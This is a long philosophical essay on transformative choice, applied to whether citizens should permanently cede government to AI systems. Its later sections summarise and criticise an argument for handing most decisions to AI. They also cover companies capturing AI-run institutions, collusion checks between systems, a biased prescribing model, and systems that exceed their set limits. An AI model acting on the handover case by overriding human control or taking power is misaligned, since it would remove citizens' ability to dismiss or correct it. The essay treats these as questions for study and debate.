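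Randell objects that this method leaves out the value that some people find in risk. Mountaineers value reaching a summit partly because they might have failed, so asking how much they would value a guaranteed summit is asking about a different experience. Some people may value self-government in the same way, because it leaves them free to make wrong decisions. Pettigrew suggested to Randell that a chooser could assign utilities to an act together with its outcome, so that the riskiness of the act is part of what she values. Randell replies that this only smuggles the risk into the description of the outcome.

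Even if the method works for each self, the choice of 0 and 10 was arbitrary. The citizen could have described the same preferences using 20 and 60. Averaging two selves' utilities without checking that their scales match is like averaging a temperature in Celsius with one in Fahrenheit.

The zero of the scale matters as well as the size of its units. Suppose we subtract 3 from every utility of the later self who has delegated. This doesn't change her preferences, but she now gives delegation 6 instead of 9, and delegation loses at every weight. In a committee with fixed membership, subtracting 3 from one member's utilities would lower every option equally and leave their ranking unchanged. But the self who has delegated exists only if the citizen delegates, so the subtraction lowers only that option.

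One simple remedy is to set every self's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. Pettigrew rejects it because of people like Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his 0 and raises the utility of everything between it and his best outcome, including a lemon ice cream, although he likes the ice cream no more than before.

Isaacs requires two anchor points, meaning two distinct outcomes, each of which has the same value for both selves. Suppose the citizen's present self gives outcomes A and B utilities of 1 and 5, and her later self gives them 24 and 40. If A and B are anchor points, we can convert the later self's utilities to the present self's scale by subtracting 20 and dividing by 4. If her later self gives delegation 56, that converts to 9. As Villiger reports, Isaacs doubts that such anchors always exist, and Villiger thinks that ordinary statistics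 on how people value their lives almost certainly lack them.

Pettigrew shows why small pleasures don't work as anchors, even though giving up control would hardly change how much the citizen likes chocolate ice cream. Utilities belong to whole outcomes, and an outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream is also one in which she either governs herself or doesn't. If she has come to love delegation, she will value an outcome with both ice cream and delegation more than she used to. How much she prefers chocolate to vanilla may stay constant, which would give her present and future utility scales a common unit but would not fix a common zero.

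His own solution, which he calls matching intervals, compares the size of a change over time with the size of a difference at one time. Suppose that on the citizen's present scale, the gap between governing herself in good health and governing herself in constant pain is 7. If her later self can judge that she now values delegation more by as much as that gap, its utility has risen from 2 to 9. A second such judgement, about another outcome, fixes the rest of her later scale. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make these comparisons, because they do not need to know the absolute strength of any desire.

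People do say things like this, for instance that they have come to love a new town as much as they ever loved the old one. But the later self, who remembers both sets of values, is best placed to judge, and the citizen has to choose before that self exists. She can only predict the judgement or ask others whose values changed in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul, in a 2022 review of Pettigrew's book, doubted whether such comparisons are meaningful. The encyclopedia also cites research on how disabled people judge their own welfare as evidence that the comparisons are difficult. If a man rates his life at 8 out of 10 both before and after losing his sight, he may be just as well off, or his idea of an 8 may have changed.

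R. A. Briggs, who first raised the problem of comparing one person's selves, has proposed an alternative. On the encyclopedia's account, it gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some time in her life over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, and does not favour present preferences over future ones. This seems right for someone looking back, since a woman who stayed childless need not defer to the preferences she would have had as a mother. It is less useful to the citizen before she chooses, because her choice determines which later preferences she will actually have. If she delegates, she will like delegation, and if she refuses, she will like governing herself.

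### Treating a future self as a stranger

Paul also objects in the review that Pettigrew's theory treats a person's future selves as third parties. A planner could use the same formula to combine the wishes of people who have never met. Paul thinks this is inappropriate because a person deciding about her own future is asking about a life she herself will live, and a transformative experience puts her connection to that life in doubt.

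*Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, a paper on AI simulations of individual people, describes someone who knows that if she joined a cult, she would come to endorse it enthusiastically. Suppose she gives cult life −10 now but would give it 20 as a member, and that all her selves would give staying out 5. She should then join whenever her present self gets less than half the weight. To most people, this would look like letting the fanatic she would become overrule her. Villiger argues that even if AI could predict a person's new values accurately, she would still be alienated from the self who held them.

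Pettigrew can reply that the selves already disagree before anyone adds up their utilities, and that calling them a single integrated person does not determine which values she should act on. His theory also does not require her to treat them as strangers, since they are members of one group and she can give more weight to those she feels connected to. People already do something similar when they pay into a pension for their seventy-year-old selves, whose tastes they can only guess. In his earlier paper, Pettigrew also wondered whether deferring to one's own future values is inauthentic in the way that deferring to society's values is. Saving for one's old age does not seem inauthentic.

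Weighting by closeness works well for ordinary changes but less well for radical ones. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that he will lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if this happens, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Weighting by closeness would give his later self almost no weight, so he would act on his present values. This result matches his own view, but only because he had already decided that the later man would not be him. The citizen hasn't decided this, so to set her weights she has to judge how much of herself would survive ten years of deferring, and she cannot yet imagine what being that person would be like. The formula also does not adjust the later self's 9, even if the AI system itself brought it about.

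### When the selves belong to many people

Since the plan would govern everyone, a government could try to extend the sum to the present and later selves of every person in the country, giving each self a weight.

Finding a common scale then becomes harder, because matching intervals requires someone who remembers holding both sets of values, and nobody has been both the exhausted carer and the retired judge. The economist John Harsanyi suggested that an observer could imagine being each person in turn and ask whether she would rather be the judge under the plan or the carer without it. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this accurately even for their own very different future selves.

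Letting the chooser set the weights also becomes much harder to defend. A woman may give less weight to her later self because that self has different values, but she can't discount her neighbour for that reason. A person who gives something up now may also enjoy the benefit later in life, whereas if the plan humiliates the judge and relieves the carer, the judge gets nothing in return.

Counting future people equally can require a government to cede control even though every living voter opposes it. Suppose every living voter shares the citizen's present utilities, 2 for delegation and 6 for self-government, and that everyone who lives later would give delegation 9 if their country had chosen it and self-government 7 if it had chosen that. Over a long enough period, they could easily hold 70 per cent of the weight. Delegation then scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9, and self-government scores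 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7.

Future people would give delegation a score of 9 only because we had chosen it for them. Delegation therefore differs from the sacrifices we already accept for people not yet born, such as paying to limit climate change, since they will want to be safe from floods whatever we do. In a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, Pettigrew discusses a related worry that Paul raised with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. If a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because it changed them. Pettigrew looks to his theory for a better test than later approval. A weighted sum also counts the values people held beforehand, but in the example those values get only 30 per cent of the weight, which is not enough to stop the plan.

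Averaging can also overrule a group in the opposite direction. Pettigrew describes Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. It is either a biopic of the president, which Maura would value at 3 and Noni at −5, or a political drama, which Maura would value at −5 and Noni at 3. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Each is 75 per cent sure it is the kind she likes, so going has an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 for each of them, and both want to go. But the average of their utilities is −1 whichever kind of film it is, so by Pettigrew's method they should stay at home.

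Support for the AI plan could have the same structure. Half the voters might back it because they expect the system to cut taxes, and the other half because they expect it to spend more on hospitals. The whole country could vote in favour even though people would be worse off on average whichever the system did. Pettigrew avoids such reversals among a single person's selves by requiring the person to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves would care about. Voters could similarly insist on knowing what the system would do about taxes and hospitals before agreeing to hand over the budget.

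## Deciding on outcomes and moral reasons

Voters can ask what an AI system would do about taxes and hospitals, and compare the results, without knowing what it would be like to live under the system. Several philosophers think people can make most transformative choices this way, by asking what each option would achieve and whom it would help or harm.

### Goods that are not experiences

In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen argues that how a life feels is only one of the things that make it good, and usually not the most important. He draws on Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a perfect illusion of the life of her dreams. Even someone who cared only about her own good would do better to lead that life in reality, because inside the machine she would have no real achievements or friends and little autonomy.

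The value of these goods doesn't depend on how they feel, so a person can recognise it beforehand. When the painter Gauguin left his family for Tahiti, he could not know what working there would be like, but he could know that becoming a great artist was better for him than remaining a mediocre one. He only had to judge which choice made that more likely. Kauppinen calls such choices "story-regarding", because the chooser asks whether an option would continue something worthwhile that her past efforts and commitments have led up to. The example covers only what was good for Gauguin and leaves out the moral reasons his family could have raised.

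Paul replies that the unknown value of living through an outcome may outweigh everything else. Kauppinen thinks people exaggerate this value. He argues that an experience's value lies in its contribution to happiness, and that a chooser can often estimate upper and lower limits for that contribution. Someone who has never eaten durian knows that it will be less horrible than having a tooth pulled and less enjoyable than winning a Nobel Prize. He also cites psychologists' work on impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings and for how long. People who lose a limb or fail to get a job typically return to something like their usual mood sooner than they expected. Some situations stay bad, such as living with an abusive spouse, but he thinks people can recognise these in advance.

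Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, concedes more to Paul. He accepts that the experience of parenthood decides whether it is worthwhile, but argues that people can still predict whether that experience will be good or bad. What an experience is like depends on its outward features and on the person having it, and research can connect the two. Supertasters, who have unusually sensitive taste buds, are much less likely to enjoy strong flavours, so a supertaster can expect to dislike Vegemite without knowing how it tastes. Similarly, someone with depression has some reason to expect parenthood to be hard for her at present. Such predictions narrow the range of possibilities but do not always settle a choice, because a woman who expects to enjoy parenthood may not know whether she would enjoy it more than a childless life.

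Villiger's survey lists Reuter and Messerli, Chang, and Khan among those who hold that values other than subjective value often suffice for a rational choice. Villiger disagrees because he thinks the unknown subjective value can always outweigh the known values.

### When known reasons are enough

Whether swamping is possible depends on how good or bad the experience could be. Kauppinen supposes that the experience of parenthood might be worth anything from −100 to 100 to him, and a childless life anything from 20 to 60. Parenthood could therefore be up to 160 worse or 80 better than a childless life. The value of discovering what parenthood is like adds only 10 in favour of having the child, which is too little to settle the choice.

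Other reasons could, if they were strong enough. Let K be the amount by which the known reasons favour the new life over the old one. Let L and H be the lowest and highest amounts by which the new life might feel better than the old, with a negative number meaning that it feels worse. Then:

- If K + L > 0, the new life is better however it feels.
- If K + H < 0, the old life is better however the new one feels.
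- Otherwise, the unknown value could change the answer.

With these figures, L is −160 and H is 80, so known reasons must be strong to settle the choice. They have to favour parenthood by more than 160 or oppose it by more than 80. If people adapt as well as research on impact bias suggests, the range might shrink to between −15 and 15, and known reasons worth 20 would be enough.

An unbearable present life also makes the choice easier. Suppose a man's constant pain makes his life worth −90, and an operation would end the pain but change his personality in ways nobody can predict. If no life is worse than −100, his new life can be at most 10 worse than his present one. Being able to look after his daughter again might be worth more than that. If so, he can rationally have the operation without any idea of how he will feel afterwards.

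Few citizens asked to back the AI plan are in that man's position. A country about to lose a war might be, and it could have good reason to hand over its defence to AI, though not to do so permanently. The evidence on adaptation is also less reassuring here than for parenthood. Someone who has lost a job or a limb can still decide what to do next, so her recovery is weak evidence that people would adapt to making no important decisions. Autonomy is also one of the goods that matter regardless of how it feels to have them. The citizen therefore knows that the plan promises her medicine and income, and that it would take away at least one thing that matters, her autonomy.

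### Acting as the person one is now

Known reasons can also come from a person's practical identity, meaning their roles and commitments. Julia, the doctor, would go to Syria for reasons of this kind. *Choosing to be changed* gives the everyday example of someone who misses a football match because his friend's mother has died. He acts on his role as a friend, without comparing how the two evenings would feel.

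A transformative experience may change the identity that gave someone a reason to choose it. A woman who has always loved looking after other people's children might find that she does not value having her own. McQueen replies that this need not trouble someone who mainly wants to act on her present values, since she can neither predict nor control what she will value later. McQueen adds that people who change unexpectedly should revise their plans, as a doctor might leave medicine after finding it wholly unrewarding. That is sensible advice for Julia, who can fly home, but a citizen who voted for the permanent plan out of concern for the sick could not reverse it if she came to regret her vote.

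Still, unlike curiosity, concern for the sick is a reason she could give her neighbours. If AI control would save many lives, they would have to weigh those lives even if they hated the idea of living under it.

### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes this reasoning much further. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The essay argues that humanity should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, for three main reasons.

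1. AI systems could be more virtuous than people. Evolution was indifferent to morality, but engineers can build a system with moral aims, so there is less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous it could be.
2. They could be much more competent at hard problems, such as dividing up the resources of space or stopping small groups from using future weapons to destroy a civilisation.
3. They could act in time. If technology advances very fast, some decisions may have to be made faster than any human can make them.

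Bentham's Bulldog argues that leaving people in charge and having AI advise them would not be enough, because people would reject the advice they most needed. Most people ignore the suffering of wild animals, and would probably keep ignoring it if a superintelligent system told them it mattered. Giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

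The essay does not recommend handing over to today's systems. It sets six conditions.

| Condition | What people should look for first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the systems are not hiding other aims, from how they behave when they could misbehave or from study of their inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and skill that professional philosophers or benchmarks could assess |
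| No lock-in | Willingness to change their values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to humans before they take over most decisions |
| Testing | Success in lower-stakes work such as running a company, then a period of making high-stakes decisions together with people |

Bentham's Bulldog also wants an early handover to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. Such a handover would be broad delegation as long as the process worked. In the long run, though, Bentham's Bulldog expects humans to lose control of most important decisions whatever they do, and considers the choice of successor the main question.

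Paul's problem hardly affects this argument, because the argument gives little weight to what the citizen's own life would be like. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future beings to be digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) and thinks humans might neglect them on a vast scale. If billions of beings gain for every human who loses a vote, no plausible value of the citizen's own experience could outweigh their gains.

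But the size of the stakes supports the argument less than it seems to. The essay guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best future, and that the human-run default would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise. Call the value of the best future V, and suppose that the default is worth 0.01V. If a handover achieves the best future with probability p and is otherwise worth nothing, it beats the default when pV > 0.01V, so p must be above 1 per cent. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the handover beats the default when pV − (1 − p)V > 0.01V, so p must be above 50.5 per cent. V cancels out in both cases, so adding more future beings makes no difference. The decision depends on how likely the handover is to go well and how bad a failure would be. This calculation also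 leaves out the option of waiting until the odds improve.

### Alien values and captured machines

An AI that reasoned its way to new moral views might create a world people would hate. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human values will change enormously anyway unless someone locks in today's, which would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on everyone since. People could also make a deal with the AI, keeping the solar system for themselves and leaving distant space to it. If wiser versions of ourselves would want something, we have reason to want it now, just as a person has reason not to drink from a glass she would refuse if she knew it was poisoned.

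The drinker already wants to live, however, so learning about the poison only helps her get what she wants. Moral reflection might change her basic aims. Her ideally reflective self would then be one more future self with different values, and she would need a reason to defer to it. Someone who believes in objective moral truths has such a reason if the system can find those truths. For anyone else, Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise among the views people would reach after reflection. A commenter on the essay at Forethought doubts that the information needed for this exists, saying that people keep trying to explain the commenter's own vote for Brexit and always get the reasons wrong.

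Another reader there raises a more practical worry. Companies and states can rewrite an AI system, which nobody can do to a person. A company could build a virtuous system, wait until it ran the courts and the army, and then alter it, capturing every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. This would make capture harder, but a few companies could still conspire, and a system with good values at the handover may not still have them ten years later.

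A third comment at Forethought identifies a tension between two of the essay's conditions. If alignment means sharing human values, a system that concluded those values were wrong would have to ignore its own conclusion or stop being aligned. Its makers could avoid this by making it aim to do whatever is right. But people would then find it harder to check its work, because when it disagreed with them, they could not easily tell whether it had a moral insight or a fault.

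### How much trust delegation needs

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out how far someone must trust an agent before delegating decisions to it. They begin with a person and an agent who want the same things but have different beliefs. She totally trusts the agent if, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she comes to expect at least t as well:

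E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here X is a quantity, such as the number of years a patient will live. E(X) is the agent's estimate of X, and E_π is the person's own expectation. The condition must hold for every X and every t. Dorst and colleagues had already proved that the person should be willing to delegate every decision to the agent if and only if she totally trusts it.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two possible states of the world and two options. Their numbers could describe a patient whose infection is equally likely to be bacterial or viral. The right drug is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. She can't tell which infection she has, so either drug has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

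An AI system examines the patient. If the infection is bacterial, the system assigns that a probability of 0.8, so it values the antibiotic at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the antiviral at −0.6. If the infection is viral, the system assigns that a probability of 0.9, so it values the antiviral at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the antibiotic at −0.8. It is never certain, but it chooses the right drug in both cases. Delegating is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 to her, compared with 0 for deciding herself.

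Suppose the system's maker sells antibiotics, and the system adds 1 to the value it assigns to prescribing an antibiotic. If the infection is viral, the system assigns the antibiotic a value of −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, below the antiviral's 0.8. It chooses correctly despite its bias, and delegating is still worth 1.

The next patient is healthy. An antibiotic would do her slight harm, worth −0.1, and going home without one is worth 0. The system's bias adds 1 to the value of the antibiotic, so it scores the drug at 0.9 and prescribes it. She would have done better to decide for herself. Cutting the bias to 0.01 would not fully solve the problem, because the system would still prescribe a drug that did her 0.001 of harm.

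Herrmann and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, given some technical assumptions. A person should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent only if the agent shares every preference between acts that she would have after learning what it believes and wants. This requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating only some decisions requires much less, because she can choose those in which the agent's better judgement outweighs its different aims. People do this when they hire a financial adviser even though they would rather not pay the adviser's fees.

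The agent may also have options that she lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. If its worst option is better for her than her own best one, she gains by delegating even if the agent is trying to harm her. An AI system that could invent new medicines might be worth using despite some misalignment. But greater reach can also give a system worse options, such as sophisticated ways to manipulate people.

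A standard that covers every possible decision is too strict for choosing a government. Nobody should reject an excellent government over 0.001 of harm, and Herrmann and colleagues allow a person to delegate when she expects to gain on average. However, a citizen who cedes control can't take back the kinds of decision the system turns out to make badly. The decisions she cedes include whether the system should stay in power, where a modest difference in values could matter a great deal. People can often learn by trial and error what to delegate, but Herrmann and colleagues point out that this works less well as the stakes rise.

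Their model also holds the person's values fixed, so a system can become better aligned only by coming closer to what she wants. Under the AI plan, her values might instead shift toward the system's aims. If the healthy patient came to like taking antibiotics as much as the system favored prescribing them, the two would no longer disagree, and by her new values she would be right to delegate. The model provides no way to decide whether she should judge by those values or by her original ones.

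### Whether current systems meet the condition

Current AI systems don't meet the requirements for delegating everything to them. Herrmann and colleagues say that total trust is rare in practice, and warn that AI systems built on neural networks may have preferences that are circular or change with the context. A system without settled values is hard to align with anyone's values. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that today's models are already friendlier and more reflective than people, and would probably prefer the decisions of Anthropic's model Claude to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job, but accepts that it isn't, and that current models hallucinate and struggle with long tasks.

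A model with settled values could still exceed its authority. If a developer's tests showed that a new model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it, people would have a strong reason not to let it make every decision, since some decisions concern the limits on its own power. They might still let it handle tasks where overstepping would do little damage.

### Self-government as a moral reason

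Even if a later system met every condition, people might still object to ceding control to it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that superhuman AI might treat people well, but "the future would belong to it, not us". He thinks humanity as a whole should decide deliberately whether to take such an irreversible step. One reader at Forethought made a similar point using the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi's marsh pheasant, which would rather walk a hundred steps for a drink than live like a king in a cage.

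The objection to being ruled goes beyond a dislike of confinement. If a foreign power could run a country better than its inhabitants, and everyone knew it, many people would still think the inhabitants were entitled to govern themselves. People must obey laws or be punished, so it is reasonable for them to want a share in making those laws, and to feel that they lack equal standing if they have none.

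Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results, since we already elect representatives to decide for us, children cannot vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments scientists develop. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because voters can remove their representatives, children grow up and can then vote, and patients can refuse a treatment they had no part in developing, while people under the permanent plan could do nothing comparable.

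The essay's reply about digital minds is harder to answer. If such minds are conscious and will greatly outnumber humans, keeping all power in human hands would disenfranchise nearly everyone. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake should take this seriously, because the same principle would protect digital minds. But the argument supports sharing power with digital minds once there is good reason to think they have interests of their own, not handing power to a system that no one can dismiss. Even sharing power would need safeguards, since a company that could copy its systems by the million could win any election.

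Another reader at Forethought observes that most people have almost no political power now, and might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent AI. This could well be true of someone who spends her days filling in forms for housing benefit. Her vote rarely changes anything, but she and millions of others can still vote out a government. The permanent plan would end that, even if it gave her much more freedom in her daily life.

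Self-government does not outweigh every other concern. If AI courts would free thousands of innocent prisoners, those prisoners could fairly ask why they should stay in jail so that other people can keep choosing who appoints the judges. This is a reason to let AI decide cases, but not to give up the power to dismiss it. The prisoners would be just as free if voters kept that power, and they might need it themselves if the AI later began to convict innocent people.

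## Commitment, aspiration and choice beyond reasons

A person can weigh every outcome and every moral reason she knows of and still not know whether to have a child. She might then conclude that reasons cannot settle the matter, create a reason of her own, or act on reasons she only partly understands. Philosophers have defended each of these responses.

### Opting

In her mid-1980s essay *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Someone offered a bowl of identical sweets has no reason to prefer any of them, so they just pick one. At the other extreme are decisions like Edward VIII's to give up the throne for the woman he loved. She calls these decisions "opting" and identifies four characteristics they share.

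- The decision is likely to change the person's core beliefs and values abruptly.
- She can't go back, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows this, and believes that she has a real choice between at least two options.
- The option she rejects stays with her, and she may judge her life by comparing it with the one she turned down.

Ullmann-Margalit calls the beliefs and desires behind a person's decisions their "rationality base", and opting replaces one base with another. The person has only their old values to decide with, but they can't calculate their new values from these because opting changes how they assign values. By contrast, a gambler who hears that a horse is lame can work out what the news means for his other bets.

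"Rational" can mean optimal, reasonable or merely not mad, and the argument rules out only that opting can be optimal, so opters aren't necessarily mad. Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether opting can be reasonable, and an Oxford University Press blog post, *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021), still treats the question as open. Her one suggestion is to break the decision into reversible steps, but a person who manages this is no longer opting.

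Much like Isaacs, Chang (2015) replies in *Transformative Choices* that the chooser can go by her present preferences once she has taken account of her likely future ones. This gives her an answer, but only from her present point of view. In *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who had them. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. He had foreseen the change, and his informed preferences had been against it. Whether he opted correctly depends on whether we judge by his preferences before the change or after it.

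The later essay also argues that people cannot give reasons for their most basic norms, because any reason would presuppose those norms, just as a proof presupposes its axioms. In *Changing one’s mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) objects that nobody's beliefs are organised like a system of geometry. People revise a norm when they find that it leads to results they can't accept, much as scientists revise a theory that keeps failing its tests. I think that is right, so opting is not wholly beyond reasons. A person can have good reasons to leave her old life even if she can't tell whether the values she will acquire are any better.

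### Converting, and being told there is no choice

A convert also knows her life is about to change, but she doesn't see herself as making a decision. She feels there is no other way, and afterwards she regards her old life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live among the peasants. Gustav Mahler probably didn't convert in her sense when he became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career. Reasons are supposed to guide an opter, whereas psychological motives and physical causes usually bring about a conversion.

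Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people who find opting too hard may make it look like conversion by concentrating on one option until it seems inevitable. A country could do this with AI. If its citizens keep hearing that every country will eventually hand over its decisions, they may feel there is nothing left to decide. Whether other countries will is a factual question, and citizens should ask for evidence before they accept that they have no choice. Ji worries that AI systems themselves can have this effect while leaving people with the outward signs of having chosen.

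For many of the citizens who voted on it, the permanent plan to cede control to AI would have all four marks of opting. But Ullmann-Margalit limits her account to personal decisions. She excludes decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war or a judge's to pass a death sentence. A minister's decision to sign the handover would be excluded too. A voter's decision is somewhere in between, because she is deciding about both her own life and her neighbours' lives. She cannot determine by reasons which life would be best for her, but that does not justify her in choosing for her neighbours.

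The argument would support refusal as much as acceptance. If anything, it favours the five-year trial, since the one strategy Ullmann-Margalit calls reasonable works by removing the point of no return.

### Parity and commitment

Chang thinks that a choice need not be arbitrary when reasons run out. She says a choice can transform someone either through a later event or through the act of choosing itself. For example, a traumatic experience in a dangerous career may leave a cheerful person withdrawn and fearful. But a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her luxuries to volunteer in a war zone may become a different sort of person by deciding to go, before she has treated anyone there.

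The second kind of transformation depends on what Chang calls parity. Suppose that having a child would be neither better nor worse for a woman than staying child-free. The two lives may still not be equally good. Chang tests whether they are by adding a small improvement to life with a child, such as a part-time nanny. If the two original lives were equally good, having a child and a nanny would be better than staying child-free. If it isn't better, the original lives were not equally good.

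In such a case, Chang says the options are on a par. They are comparable and similar in value, but good in such different ways that they can't be ranked exactly. This explains why it would be odd to decide whether to become a parent by tossing a coin, which would be sensible if the options were equal.

When her reasons from the world are on a par, the woman can commit herself to some feature of one option, such as the bond between parent and child. Chang holds that this act of will creates a further reason, which philosophers call a voluntarist or will-based reason. The woman now has most reason to have a child. She has also changed who she is, because the two lives are no longer on a par for her. Rebecca Chan (2016) argues in *Religious Experience, Voluntarist Reasons, and the Transformative Experience Puzzle* that such reasons can make it rational either to undergo a transformative experience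 or to avoid one.

One objection is that people could then justify anything by committing to it. A gangster, for example, could give himself a reason to shoot his enemy in the knees. Chang answers that given reasons have "first dibs", meaning that a will-based reason can decide the matter only when the given reasons don't settle it. The gangster has overwhelming reasons not to shoot, so his commitment can't justify shooting. Likewise, if motherhood would make a woman suicidal, she can't make it the right choice by willing it.

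### Is the AI plan on a par with refusing it?

This answer deals with the gangster, but it makes everything depend on whether the options are on a par. When Chang discusses parenthood, she assumes for simplicity that only the chooser's own well-being matters. But the AI plan would affect millions of other people, and large effects on others usually give the chooser strong reasons for or against an option.

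Options can still be on a par when the stakes are large. Someone could reasonably find that neither freeing innocent prisoners through AI courts nor preserving self-government outweighs the other. But if voters could free the same prisoners and keep the power to dismiss the AI, the given reasons alone would make that option better than the permanent plan. Commitment to the permanent plan would then count for no more than the gangster's commitment does.

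People can also easily mistake ignorance for parity. Villiger lists ignorance of relevant facts as one of several rival explanations of why some choices are hard. Suppose the permanent plan would be worth either 10 or −10 to a citizen, refusal would be worth 0, and she has no idea how likely each result is. She would still be undecided if one option came with a tax rebate worth 0.1. One option is better by about 10, but because she doesn't know which, the two might appear to pass the small-improvement test for parity.

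Chang's test concerns how good the options actually are, but a chooser can apply it only to her own judgement of them, so she may confuse ignorance with parity. Chang says that when options are on a par, it is a mistake to keep searching for facts that would make one of them better. But if the citizen is merely ignorant, she should keep searching, and committing herself would be a gamble.

The appeal to commitment is more convincing when someone delegates decisions about her own life. A retired engineer might enjoy managing her savings and her house, but also want to spend her mornings painting. If these lives are on a par for her, she can commit to painting and let an AI system manage the savings and the house. But this is only broad delegation, because her commitment doesn't require her to give up the power to dismiss the system.

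### Committing to make fewer commitments

Someone might want to go further and make herself into a person who permanently leaves the important decisions to AI. This is not contradictory. A nun who vows obedience makes one large commitment and many fewer afterwards, and her life may express who she is better than a series of independent decisions would. An AI government would presumably also still let citizens make small commitments, and Chang thinks that people change themselves a little even when they commit to chocolate mousse over a fruit cup.

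As long as the nun stands by her vow, her own will is part of what keeps her in the convent. Commitment could also explain why a citizen cedes control to AI, but the arrangement continues even if she later stops believing in it, because she has no way out.

The citizen might answer that she wants to be bound, like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. Ulysses expected the song to make him irrational, so he had good reason to overrule his later self. The citizen has no such reason to distrust a later wish to govern herself. If she wanted to leave because the system had become unjust, her later self would be the one thinking clearly.

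### What AI can contribute to a commitment

An AI system could still help her decide what to commit to. Villiger imagines someone choosing between becoming a physician or a philosopher, options that are on a par for him. Talking to a chatbot might lead him to realise that he wants to take responsibility for other people's well-being. He might also find a reason in the chatbot's text, such as the wish to pursue truth whether or not it is useful, and adopt it as his own.

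But he has to recognise the reason and endorse it. Villiger thinks that someone who asks ChatGPT which career to choose and simply commits to its answer has no reason for his commitment, because language models produce text and do not think. That premise is open to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A friend can think, and it would still be odd to become a physician just because a friend said so. Someone who doesn't want to commit can let the system choose for him, but then he is using it as he would use a coin toss.

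An AI system that takes over decisions may also fail to recognise which options are on a par. Suppose tennis and football are on a par for a woman. If she commits to tennis, she will keep choosing it, just as if she had always preferred it. If she never commits and plays whichever comes up, she will look indifferent. Villiger concludes that a system which learns from behaviour can hardly detect parity, and may treat a hard choice as an easy one. He sketches a way to flag likely cases by looking for options that offer different kinds of value, where neither is clearly better.

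A flag would be useful to a citizen who still decides for herself, but much less useful once she had ceded control. The system could report that more money for hospitals and more money for schools were on a par, but no citizen would have the power to commit the country to either.

### Aspiration

A person may also move towards a new life gradually rather than through a single choice. Callard calls this aspiration, which Ji describes as the agency through which someone works towards a value she does not yet fully understand. For example, a man who finds poetry dull might join a reading group because his friends plainly get something out of it. His reasons are provisional. He wants to keep his friends company and suspects he is missing something, but he hopes to have a better reason once he can enjoy the poems. He differs from someone who chooses revelation because he is trying to learn to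 appreciate one particular thing, and from Chang's chooser because he hopes to find a reason that is already there.

How can his effort be rational if he can't say what is good about its goal? After a year in the group he may approve of whatever it has taught him, but so might a recruit to a cult. The best reply is that he already understands a little and can check his progress. Some poems begin to move him and others don't, he can argue with other readers, and he can leave. Cults tend to make all of this difficult. Aspiration is therefore easiest to defend when people can test what they are learning and give it up.

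A citizen who cedes control to AI might be aspiring to a life with more time for friendship or prayer. In that case AI is only a means, and she needs to delegate only enough to free up that time. She might instead aspire to humility, like a novice who practises obedience. But a novice works at becoming humble, while a citizen under the permanent plan might become content to defer simply because she had got used to it, in which case her values would have changed without any aspiration on her part.

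A more ambitious answer is that humanity could aspire to moral truths it cannot yet grasp, with a wiser AI as its teacher. Bentham's Bulldog, who expects advanced AI to reason better about morality than people do, might find this attractive. But a good teacher helps students see things for themselves, and people who no longer made moral decisions would have little chance to practise what they were learning. If nobody understood the AI's decisions, they might still be excellent, but the citizens would not be aspiring to anything, and the case for ceding control would rest on good outcomes.

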